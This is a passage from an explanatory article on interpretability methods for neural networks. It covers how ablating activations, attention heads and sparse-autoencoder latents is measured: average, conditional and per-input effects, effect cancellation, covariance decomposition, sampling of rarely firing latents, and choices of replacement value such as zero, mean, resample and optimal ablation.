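# Measuring the Importance of Neural Network Features by Ablation: Average and Input-Specific Effects

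## What it means to ablate a feature

Ablation is a standard method in interpretability research for finding out which internal parts of a neural network matter to its output. A researcher removes one part, or replaces its value with one that should carry no information about the input, and measures how the output changes. Researchers can average this change over a large sample of inputs, or report it for a single input, class of inputs or task. The choice often affects which parts appear important, because a part that matters little on average may determine the output on the few inputs where it is used.

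In ablation work, a feature is any quantity inside a network that a researcher can edit separately from the rest. Which quantities qualify depends on how the network computes its output.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those in earlier layers, using weights that stay fixed after training. These new numbers are called activations, and they vary with the input.

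A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in a way that much later work has adopted. At every token position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

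A transformer layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the current and earlier positions into the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call each output of the nonlinear function a neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's contribution is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

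After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The output is therefore a probability for every possible next token, even if the user sees only the token that the software picks. Ablating a feature can change any of these probabilities.

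The number of features in a model depends on how finely one divides it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google with 26 layers. The same model has 239,616 MLP neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Single neurons are awkward units to study because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*. The residual stream is also hard to divide into meaningful units, since nothing in the model's design gives its individual coordinates their own meaning.

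Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one response to the problem. An SAE is a small separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation that varies by token and is usually zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

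The reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ the error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to capture. In the small model they studied, the error made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations. It can be much larger. For the Gemma SAEs that Li and Subramani used, the unexplained share ran from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one.

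An error of that size matters when someone wants to remove a single latent $k$. Setting $f_k$ to zero and feeding the sum of the remaining terms back into the model also removes the error, because the sum lacks $\varepsilon$ and the edited vector is $x - f_k v_k - \varepsilon$. With half the variance in the error term, most of the damage might have nothing to do with the latent. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original vector and changing only the latent's contribution. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image models, gives the general rule for multiplying a latent's activation by $\gamma$, which is to add $(\gamma - 1) f_k v_k$ to $x$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives $x - f_k v_k$, which removes the latent and keeps the error. Li and Subramani get the same vector by storing $\varepsilon$ from the unedited run and adding it back after the edit.

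Where a latent is inactive, $f_k$ is already zero, so setting it to zero does nothing at that position. Ablating the latent may still affect a later prediction, because attention heads carry information forward from positions where the latent did fire. Such effects are common. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 pairs of a latent and a task in which zeroing the latent had a non-negligible attributed effect. In 213 of them, the latent never fired at the final position, from which the model predicts the answer.

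### One ablation, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". A researcher might suspect that a certain latent in a middle layer helps the model answer "Rome".

The researcher runs the model on the prompt and stores the output, which is the probability of every possible next token. In this run, the latent might have an activation of 4 at the word "Colosseum". The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt again. This run is identical until the chosen layer, where the researcher's code overwrites the 4 with a replacement value, often zero or the latent's mean. Later layers compute as usual from the altered stream, so the edit can spread to other positions and change what later heads and neurons do. Finally, the researcher compares the two outputs. If the probability of "Rome" drops from 0.80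 in the first run to 0.35 in the second, the latent was contributing to the answer on this prompt.

Ablating a head or a neuron works the same way, except that there is no SAE and no error term to account for. To survey a whole model, the researcher repeats the second run for each feature.

The comparison doesn't show what the feature contributed. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the activations for this prompt encode several facts, including that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Removing any of these could lower the probability of "Rome".

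### Intervention and observation

An ablation is an intervention, which researchers write in a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. If $m(x)$ measures the output on input $x$, then $m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f = 0))$ is the same measure with feature $f$ forced to zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such an intervention as substituting a constant for the rule that normally computes a variable. Everything downstream still follows its usual rules. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between the normal run and the edited one as the basic quantity of causal interpretability. Papers differ in the order of subtraction, so the sign of a published effect needs checking.

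Forcing $f$ to zero differs from looking at inputs on which $f$ happens to be zero. Those inputs differ from the rest in many other ways, any of which could account for a difference in output. The two runs of an ablation initially differ only in the edit. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments. Geiger and colleagues contrast them with weather, brains and economies, whose smallest variables nobody can measure and set exactly.

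Much interpretability work is observational. Researchers look for the inputs on which a feature fires, or train a classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations. Either method can show that the activations carry information about the input, but not whether the network uses that information.

Templeton and colleagues went through both stages with one latent. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on other mistakes such as division by zero, but not on a typo in ordinary English. These examples supported interpreting it as a latent for errors in code, but, as the researchers noted, they showed only what the latent responds to. To test its effect on the output, they set the latent to three times its maximum activation on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it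 far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. Both experiments are interventions but not ablations, because they push the latent to values it would never take by itself. They therefore show what the latent can do more than what it normally does, but they do establish that it influences the output, which no list of activating examples could.

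### Measuring the change

Comparing two outputs requires a number, and researchers use several.

Accuracy is the share of test questions on which the model's most probable token is the right one. It is easy to understand, but it misses changes in probability that leave the top token the same. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can miss real contributors or give all the credit to whichever one happens to change the outcome.

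Training minimises the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the correct token's probability has fallen by about a tenth. Ablating a single latent often has an effect of about that size or smaller. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated latents one at a time and added up the 50 largest effects in each model. The sum was 4.83 nats per prediction for GPT-2, or roughly 0.1 per latent, and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B, or about 0.016 per latent.

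The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it would be the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Features that make names in general more likely don't affect it, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree, but it can change because the wrong answer's logit changed, even if the right answer's logit stayed the same.

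These three measures all need someone to say which token is correct or which answers to compare. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does not. It measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. If $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the distribution after the ablation, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

For each token, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the old probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

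Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and an ablation moves their probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), about −0.29, and the second contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.80, so the KL divergence is about 0.51 nats. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives about 0.37 nats. Ablation studies commonly put the original distribution first, as *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) does for single latents in Pythia-410M, a small open model.

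With a real vocabulary, the values vary widely between latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) selected latents whose directions favour a coherent set of output tokens. It paired each with a latent that did not meet this criterion but had a direction of about the same length and fired at the same place in the same prompt. Across 16 sets of measurements, the median KL divergence from removing a latent ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 for the selected latents and from 0.0001 to 0.005 for their matches.

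### Two features

A researcher can measure the effect of removing a latent on just the tokens where it fires, or average the effect over all tokens. The average over all tokens also depends on how often the latent fires, so the two measures can rank a pair of latents in opposite orders if one fires much more often than the other.

In a simplified example, latent A fires on 1% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 0.8 nats on each of them. Latent B fires on 50% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each. Neither removal affects the loss on the remaining tokens.

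| Latent | Share of tokens on which it fires | Cost of removal on those tokens | Average cost over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.8 nats | 0.008 nats |
| B | 50% | 0.02 nats | 0.010 nats |

B is more important than A when measured by average effect. But removing A where it fires does 40 times as much harm as removing B where B fires. If the nats measure an increase in loss, removing A reduces the probability of a token that depends on it to about 45% of its former value, while removing B reduces the probability of a token that depends on B to 98%.

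Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Over a million tokens, removing B increases the total loss by 10,000 nats and removing A increases it by 8,000, so an engineer who must delete one of them and cares only about total loss should delete A. A researcher who wants to explain the prediction on a token where both fire should also start with A.

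## Average, conditional and per-input effects

The two effects of removing latent A, 0.8 nats where it fires and 0.008 nats over all tokens, are averages of the same measurements over different sets of tokens. Statisticians have names for such averages because the effects of medical treatments also vary between patients. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models, applied the statistical framework of treatments and outcomes to components of language models.

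### From patients to inputs

Each patient $i$ in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the drug and $Y_i(0)$ without it. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, define the individual treatment effect as the difference, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, give the two most common averages of it:

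$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)], \qquad \text{CATE}(z) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid Z = z]$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) covers the whole population. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) covers only people with certain characteristics $z$, such as women over 60.

In an ablation, the input takes the place of the patient and the edit takes the place of the drug. If $m$ is the output measure and $r$ the replacement value, the per-input effect of ablating feature $f$ is

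$$e(x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f = r)) - m(x)$$

When $m$ is the loss, a positive effect means the ablation made the prediction worse. For a language model, an input means one prediction and all the text before it. The rest of the network stays intact, and ablating other components too may change the effect.

| In statistics | In ablation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual treatment effect | Per-input effect, $e(x)$ | Did the feature matter to this prediction? |
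| Conditional average treatment effect | Conditional effect, $\mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid x \in G]$ | How much does it matter on inputs of this kind? |
| Average treatment effect | Average effect, $\mathbb{E}[e(x)]$ | How would removing it change the model's average result on this mix of inputs? |

Some ablations take the replacement value from a second input, so each effect is defined for a pair of inputs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study of fast methods for finding important components, averages the effects over such pairs.

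A drug trial shows each patient's outcome with the drug or without it, never both. Comparing randomly chosen groups gives an estimate of the average effect, but EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide to analysing experiments, notes that researchers never see the effect on any particular person. A drug that lengthens half the patients' lives by a year and shortens the other half's by a year has the same average effect as a drug that does nothing. Researchers also can't directly measure how much the effects vary. Ding and colleagues show that the variation depends on the correlation between the two potential outcomes, which researchers can't determine from the data.

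*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that a network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine the output. An ablation study can therefore measure the effect on any single input by running the network on it a second time with the intervention, and can report conditional averages as well. In medicine, a conditional average is often the closest anyone can get to an individual effect, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton et al., 2026) warns against confusing the two.

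The researcher still has to choose the inputs, the groups and the summary.

Ablating the same latent in the same model can have a different average effect on different inputs. Suppose a latent for errors in code fires on 0.1% of tokens in general web text and 2% of tokens in student programs. If removing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats wherever it fires, its average effect is 0.0005 nats on the web text and 0.01 nats on the programs. Asiaee recommends writing every reported score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions.

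Groups should depend only on the input and the unedited run. EGAP advises against grouping people by anything the treatment could have changed, because this can bias the comparison. The equivalent mistake in ablation would be to average over only the prompts where the model's answer changed, which selects prompts with large effects and so inflates the average. A feature also doesn't necessarily matter most where the model performs worst. Similarly, Bi and colleagues point out that patients at high risk need not respond differently to treatment.

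### Firing rate times effect when active

For an SAE latent, the most natural grouping is by whether the latent is active. If it is active on a share $p$ of inputs, the law of total expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e] = p\,\mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{active}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{inactive}]$$

Zero-ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so the last term disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}[e] = p\,\mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{active}]$$

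The average effects of ablating latents A and B are products of this kind. The formula is exact even when the later layers are highly nonlinear, but it depends on how the researcher carries out the ablation.

The edit must keep the SAE's reconstruction error, because losing it would change the output even on inputs where the latent is inactive.

An input must also count as "active" if the latent fires at any edited position. Suppose the researcher zeroes the latent throughout the text and measures the loss on the next token. An earlier firing can affect that prediction through attention, so the correct $p$ is the share of predictions with at least one firing anywhere in the preceding text. This can be far higher than the share of tokens on which the latent fires. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability 1%, it fires at least once in 63% of 100-token texts. Real latents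 often fire in clusters, which lowers the 63%, but setting $p$ to 1% would still understate the average effect.

A researcher can avoid this complication by editing one position and measuring the prediction made there. The token-level firing rate is then the right one to use, but the result leaves out any effect the latent has on later predictions. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, edits a single position and measures the change there and one and three tokens later.

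The formula fails for mean ablation because mean ablation also changes the latent's activation on inputs where it is inactive. Suppose latent A fires on one token in 100, always with an activation of 4, so its mean over all tokens is 0.04. Mean ablation lowers the activation by 3.96 on the active token and raises it by 0.04 on each of the other 99, so the total increase equals the total decrease. If the loss rises by 0.79 nats on the active token and by 0.002 nats on each inactive one, the average effect is about 0.0099 nats, and a fifth of it comes from tokens where the latent did not fire. The law of total expectation still holds, but its second term, the contribution from inactive tokens, is no longer zero.

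Attention heads have the same problem under any kind of ablation. A head's output is almost never exactly zero, so removing it has some effect on almost every input.

### How much of the variation a grouping explains

Two conditional effects can differ while most of the variation lies inside the groups. To measure this, write each effect's distance from the overall mean as its distance from its group's mean plus the group mean's distance from the overall mean:

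$$e - \mathbb{E}[e] = \big(e - \mathbb{E}[e \mid G]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[e \mid G] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)$$

Then square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes because, within any group, the distances from the group's mean average to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(e \mid G)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[e \mid G]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

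Suppose we zero-ablate a latent and group the inputs by whether it is active. Let $p$ be the fraction of inputs on which it is active, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of its effects on those inputs. Its effects on inactive inputs are all zero, so the within-group part of the variance is $p\sigma^2$ and the between-group part is $p(1-p)\mu^2$. If latent A's effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats on the tokens where it is active, the within-group part is 0.0036 and the between-group part is 0.0063. Whether A is active therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in its effects, and differences among its active tokens account for the other 36%.

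Ding and colleagues develop a similar measure for trials. They split each patient's treatment effect into a part that the patient's recorded characteristics predict and a remainder they don't predict, then ask what fraction of the variance in effects the characteristics explain. They can only put bounds on that fraction for patients, but a researcher studying a network can calculate it for the inputs tested.

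This fraction shows when a conditional effect is a good substitute for per-input effects. If grouping prompts by task explains 90% of the variance, a task's average is a fair estimate of the effect on most of its prompts. If it explains 5%, the task average hides nearly as much variation as the overall average, and the researcher needs to find a better grouping or report individual effects. A high fraction does not explain why the groups differ. EGAP notes that in experiments on people, a difference between groups that were not randomly assigned is only descriptive. Similarly, a latent might matter more in long prompts because they happen to contain more code.

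### When effects cancel

All the averages so far keep the sign of each effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. In the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", suppose that latent C favours "Mary". Removing C lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 1 on prompts where "Mary" is correct, and raises it by 1 on prompts where "John" is correct. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero, even though C influences every answer.

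The table compares C with two other latents, D and E. Positive numbers mean that removing the latent does harm. Removing D lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on every prompt. Removing E lowers it by 5 on 2% of prompts and has no effect on the rest.

| Summary | C | D | E | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Does removal help or harm on balance? |
| Mean absolute effect | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | How far does removal move the output, in either direction? |
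| Root mean square | 1 | 0.1 | 0.71 | How far does it move the output, if large effects count for more? |
| Largest absolute effect | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | How much does it matter on the most affected input? |

For any feature, these numbers never decrease from the top of the table to the bottom:

$$|\mathbb{E}[e]| \le \mathbb{E}|e| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]} \le \max|e|$$

The signed mean effect of latent C is zero, so an engineer can delete C without lowering the average logit difference. But a researcher who relied on the signed mean to find out whether the model uses C would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. The mean absolute effect would be a better measure for that purpose.

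Kramár and colleagues measure how much effects cancel across a dataset with the cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x e(x)\right|}{\sum_x |e(x)|}$$

It is 1 for C and 0 for D and E. They calculated it for components of several models on the task with John and Mary, and reported that cancellation is common. They formally define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but in their gradient-based estimates they take the absolute value for each pair of inputs before averaging, to avoid missing components like C.

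Effects can also cancel within a single prompt when researchers add a component's scores across token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested this on GPT-2 small with the same task. They used gradients to estimate the importance of each connection between components, then ranked the connections twice, once by adding the signed scores across positions in each prompt before taking absolute values, and once by taking absolute values first. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%. Rankings made by one method from different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9%, so chance does not explain the gap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found milder cancellation in five models, where adding signed scores across positions lost 7–13% of the absolute total.

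Absolute values also have a weakness, because small effects never cancel. A feature that changes every output slightly, in no consistent direction, can accumulate a large total. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows how large this problem can be when adding up different components' contributions to a single prediction. In one model, the contributions that opposed the prediction totaled a median of 20 times the net total. Accounting for 90% of the prediction took tens of components with signs kept and tens of thousands with signs ignored.

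A sum of absolute scores can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues compared such sums with each connection's largest score in a prompt, and the two measures differed on 17.5% of the top 1% of connections. Squaring the effects is a compromise, since it gives large effects more weight without ignoring the rest. The largest effect suits someone worried about rare failures, but it tends to grow with the number of inputs tested, so maxima are comparable only between samples of the same size. A high percentile of the absolute effects is more stable than the maximum.

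KL divergence is never negative, so effects measured with it can't cancel, though it also can't show whether an ablation helped or harmed.

### Mean activation, mean gradient and covariance

An average effect also depends on how a latent's activation and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. The gradient $g(x)$ is the rate at which the output measure changes as the latent's activation $f(x)$ rises slightly. Zero-ablation lowers the activation by $f(x)$, so a first-order estimate of its effect, called an attribution, is $-f(x)\,g(x)$. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Applying this definition to the average attribution gives

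$$\mathbb{E}[-fg] = -\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{Cov}(f, g)$$

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves a general version of this for edits at many positions, where each position contributes its own product and covariance.

A latent's mean activation and the model's mean sensitivity to it are not enough to predict its average effect if the latent is rarely active. Suppose again that latent A has an activation of 4 on one token in 100. Its gradient on that token is −0.2, so each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. On the other 99 tokens, both the activation and the gradient are zero.

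| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.04 |
| Mean gradient | −0.002 |
| Contribution of the product of the means | 0.00008 nats |
| Contribution of the covariance | 0.00792 nats |
| Average attribution | 0.008 nats |

The product of the means accounts for 1% of the total and the covariance for 99%. The model is sensitive to the latent only where the latent fires, and averaging the activation and gradient separately loses this information. The product can also have the wrong sign. If the gradient on the other 99 tokens were 0.003 instead of zero, the mean gradient would be positive, and the product would imply that removing the latent slightly lowers the loss. The average attribution would still be 0.008, because the latent is inactive on those tokens.

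When both means are nonzero, the relative size of the two parts for an edit at one position is

$$\frac{|\text{covariance part}|}{|\text{product part}|} = |\mathrm{corr}(f,g)| \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(f)}{|\mathbb{E}[f]|} \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(g)}{|\mathbb{E}[g]|}$$

A latent that fires with constant strength on a share $p$ of tokens has a standard deviation $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its mean. This multiple is 1 for a latent that fires on half of tokens and about 10 for one that fires on 1%. In the example, the gradient varies in the same way and the correlation is perfect, so the ratio is $\sqrt{99} \times \sqrt{99} = 99$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* finds that the covariance part is also larger in trained models for a substantial share of the latents examined.

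The split is exact for attributions, but an attribution may be a poor estimate of an ablation's effect. The same paper gives an example in which the activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is the activation squared, divided by 4. The product and the covariance each contribute −0.5, so the average attribution is −1. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the inputs, so the average effect is −0.5. The gradient at 2 overstates the change because the curve flattens toward zero.

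Mean ablation has the same covariance part. But if the replacement value is the mean at each position, the average edit is zero, so the product part is zero too and the average attribution equals the covariance.

### Sampling a latent that rarely fires

If a researcher only wants to describe a fixed set of test inputs, there is no sampling error, because the effect on each input is known. Sampling error arises when the inputs are a sample from a larger distribution, and it is largest for latents that rarely fire.

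In a sample of 1,000 random tokens, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens is active on about 10, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. Ablating it on the other 990 or so has no effect. With the spread assumed for latent A above, the standard error of its average effect is about 0.003 nats, or 40% of the effect itself. Latent B fires about 500 times in the same sample. If its effects on those tokens have a standard deviation of 0.015 nats, the standard error is about 5% of its average effect. B's true average effect is larger than A's, but A's estimate would be higher in about a quarter of such samples. For a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens, about 90% of such samples would contain no active token.

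Stratified sampling avoids most of this waste. The researcher first runs the unedited model and the SAE over a large body of text, which gives a precise firing rate without any ablations. The researcher then ablates the latent only at a random sample of the tokens where it fired, and multiplies the mean effect by the firing rate. With 1,000 active tokens, the standard error of A's average effect falls to about 0.0002 nats, ignoring the small error in the firing rate. Matching that with random tokens would take roughly 280,000 ablations. There may still be too few active tokens to sample. In a test set of 384 sequences, Noël found that the median latent was active at 103 positions.

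If the ablation also affects inactive inputs, as mean ablation does, the researcher must sample both active and inactive inputs and weight the results. Suppose half the sample comes from the 1% of tokens where the latent fires. Each effect from that half gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each effect from the other half gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted mean estimates the same average effect as the mean of a random sample. Asiaee uses such weights to test more of the interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, without changing the quantity being estimated.

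Hoeffding's confidence interval, a standard choice for measurements between 0 and 1, uses only their range and the sample size. After 1,000 inputs, it extends 0.043 either side of the estimate, about five times latent A's average effect. Asiaee also tested intervals that narrow when the measurements vary little. With these, the same claims took 10 to 30 times fewer runs to establish.

Searching through many latents or groups creates a further bias, because the largest estimates tend to be inflated by chance. If 10,000 latents had no average effect, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 500 of them. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. Researchers can also choose latents on one set of inputs and measure their effects on another. EGAP warns that a statistically significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish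 that the two effects differ, so the difference needs its own test.

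## Choosing the replacement value

Changing the replacement value $r$ can change the size or sign of the per-input effect $e(x)$, and can reverse the order of two features. There is no standard choice of $r$. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task, and found that no two had used the same procedure.

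### The common choices

In the table, $x'$ is a second input drawn at random from a reference distribution, and $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$.

| Ablation | Replacement value on input $x$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What does the model do if the feature outputs nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[f(x')]$ | What does the feature's variation around its average contribute? |
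| Resample | $f(x')$ | What happens if the feature has its value from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | $f(\pi(x))$ | What does the edited detail contribute through this feature? |
| Optimal | The constant $r^*$ that changes the output least on average | How well could the model do without information from the feature? |

Zero ablation needs no reference data. It suits SAE latents, which are zero on most tokens, so later layers often receive that value in normal runs. The outputs of attention heads aren't usually zero, and Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value for such components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, discuss an exception for networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. These networks learn to treat zero as a missing value. But dropout also encourages a network to repeat the same computation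 in several places, which makes it harder to tell where a computation happens.

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference distribution, as Miller and colleagues point out. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people, a feature that helps the model recognise English still does so after ablation. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it makes the result depend heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on every French token and zero on all others. The mean over French text is 4, so ablating the latent on French text with that mean changes nothing. The mean over a mixture that is 5% French is 0.2, and using it instead removes nearly all of the activation.

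The mean can also be a value that the feature never takes. For example, a latent that is 0 on half of tokens and 4 on the rest has a mean of 2. This would not matter if the output were a linear function of the feature, with a slope unrelated to the feature's value. Li and Janson note that in that case the mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared effect on the output. But most of a network's computation is far from linear, and there the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

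Resample ablation uses only values that the feature takes naturally. The effect on a prompt depends on which other prompt supplied the value, so getting a stable estimate for a single input requires averaging over many draws. Averaging the outputs gives the same result as mean ablation if the output is linear in the feature, but usually not otherwise.

For counterfactual ablation, the researcher writes a second version of each prompt that differs only in the detail under study. In the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", known as indirect object identification, the second version changes only the names. In another standard task, the model must complete "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. Changing 1889 to 1801 makes every completion acceptable.

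This works only if the two prompts line up token by token. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same text with "not" after "is". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the value for "a" ends up at "city" and the value for "city" ends up at "in". Reordered sentences and misspelt words cause similar trouble.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it is not. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Adding random noise to the feature's own value is partial. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original. Even if counterfactual ablation of a feature has little effect, the feature may still carry a good deal of information that both prompts share.

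Even a mean can reveal the input. If only one prompt in the dataset reaches 25 tokens, the mean at position 25 is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, an ablation can harm a prediction in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used, while spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs. For example, a resampled head might supply the name "Charlie" while every other component still carries "Mary", and later layers may then produce activations that never arose in training.

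They illustrate the difference with a model that has two equally likely inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. In a version with slightly less extreme numbers than theirs, the model outputs probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) on one input and (0.01, 0.99) on the other. If the component's information is missing and the model hedges by outputting (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence from the original output is 0.64 nats, which is also the amount of information the component was supplying. If the component takes its value from the other input, the model assigns probability 0.99 to the wrong output and the divergence is 4.5 nats.

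Resample ablation inserts the wrong value half the time, so it averages 2.25 nats. Only 0.64 nats of that reflects what the model lost, and the other 1.61 comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson consider a common objection to ablations, that they push the network outside its normal range of activations, too blunt. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value, so almost any edit to a single neuron produces a combination the network has never had. Many such combinations do no harm, because later layers respond to them as they would to normal ones. Spoofing can also occur with normal activations, if they belong to the wrong input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a similar distinction between harmless departures from normal activations and "pernicious" ones, which switch on pathways that the network does not otherwise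 use. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious can depend on the claim a researcher wants to make.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed a task without the component. Here "without" means that the replacement must contain no information about the input, and "could" means that the best such replacement is the relevant one. Two total ablations both remove all of a component's information, so if one does more harm, the missing information can't explain the difference.

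Let $M(x)$ be the model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that compares the ablated output with the original, such as KL divergence. The ablation loss gap for a constant $r$ is

$$\Delta(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f = r)),\; M(x)\big)\big]$$

and the optimal constant is

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \Delta(r)$$

No total ablation has a smaller gap than $\Delta(r^*)$. For zero and mean ablation this is immediate, since both use constants. Resample ablation uses a random replacement $R$, which takes a short proof. Average over the inputs first, holding $R$ fixed, and then over $R$:

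$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f = R)),\; M(x)\big) \,\big|\, R\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_R[\Delta(R)] \ge \Delta(r^*)$$

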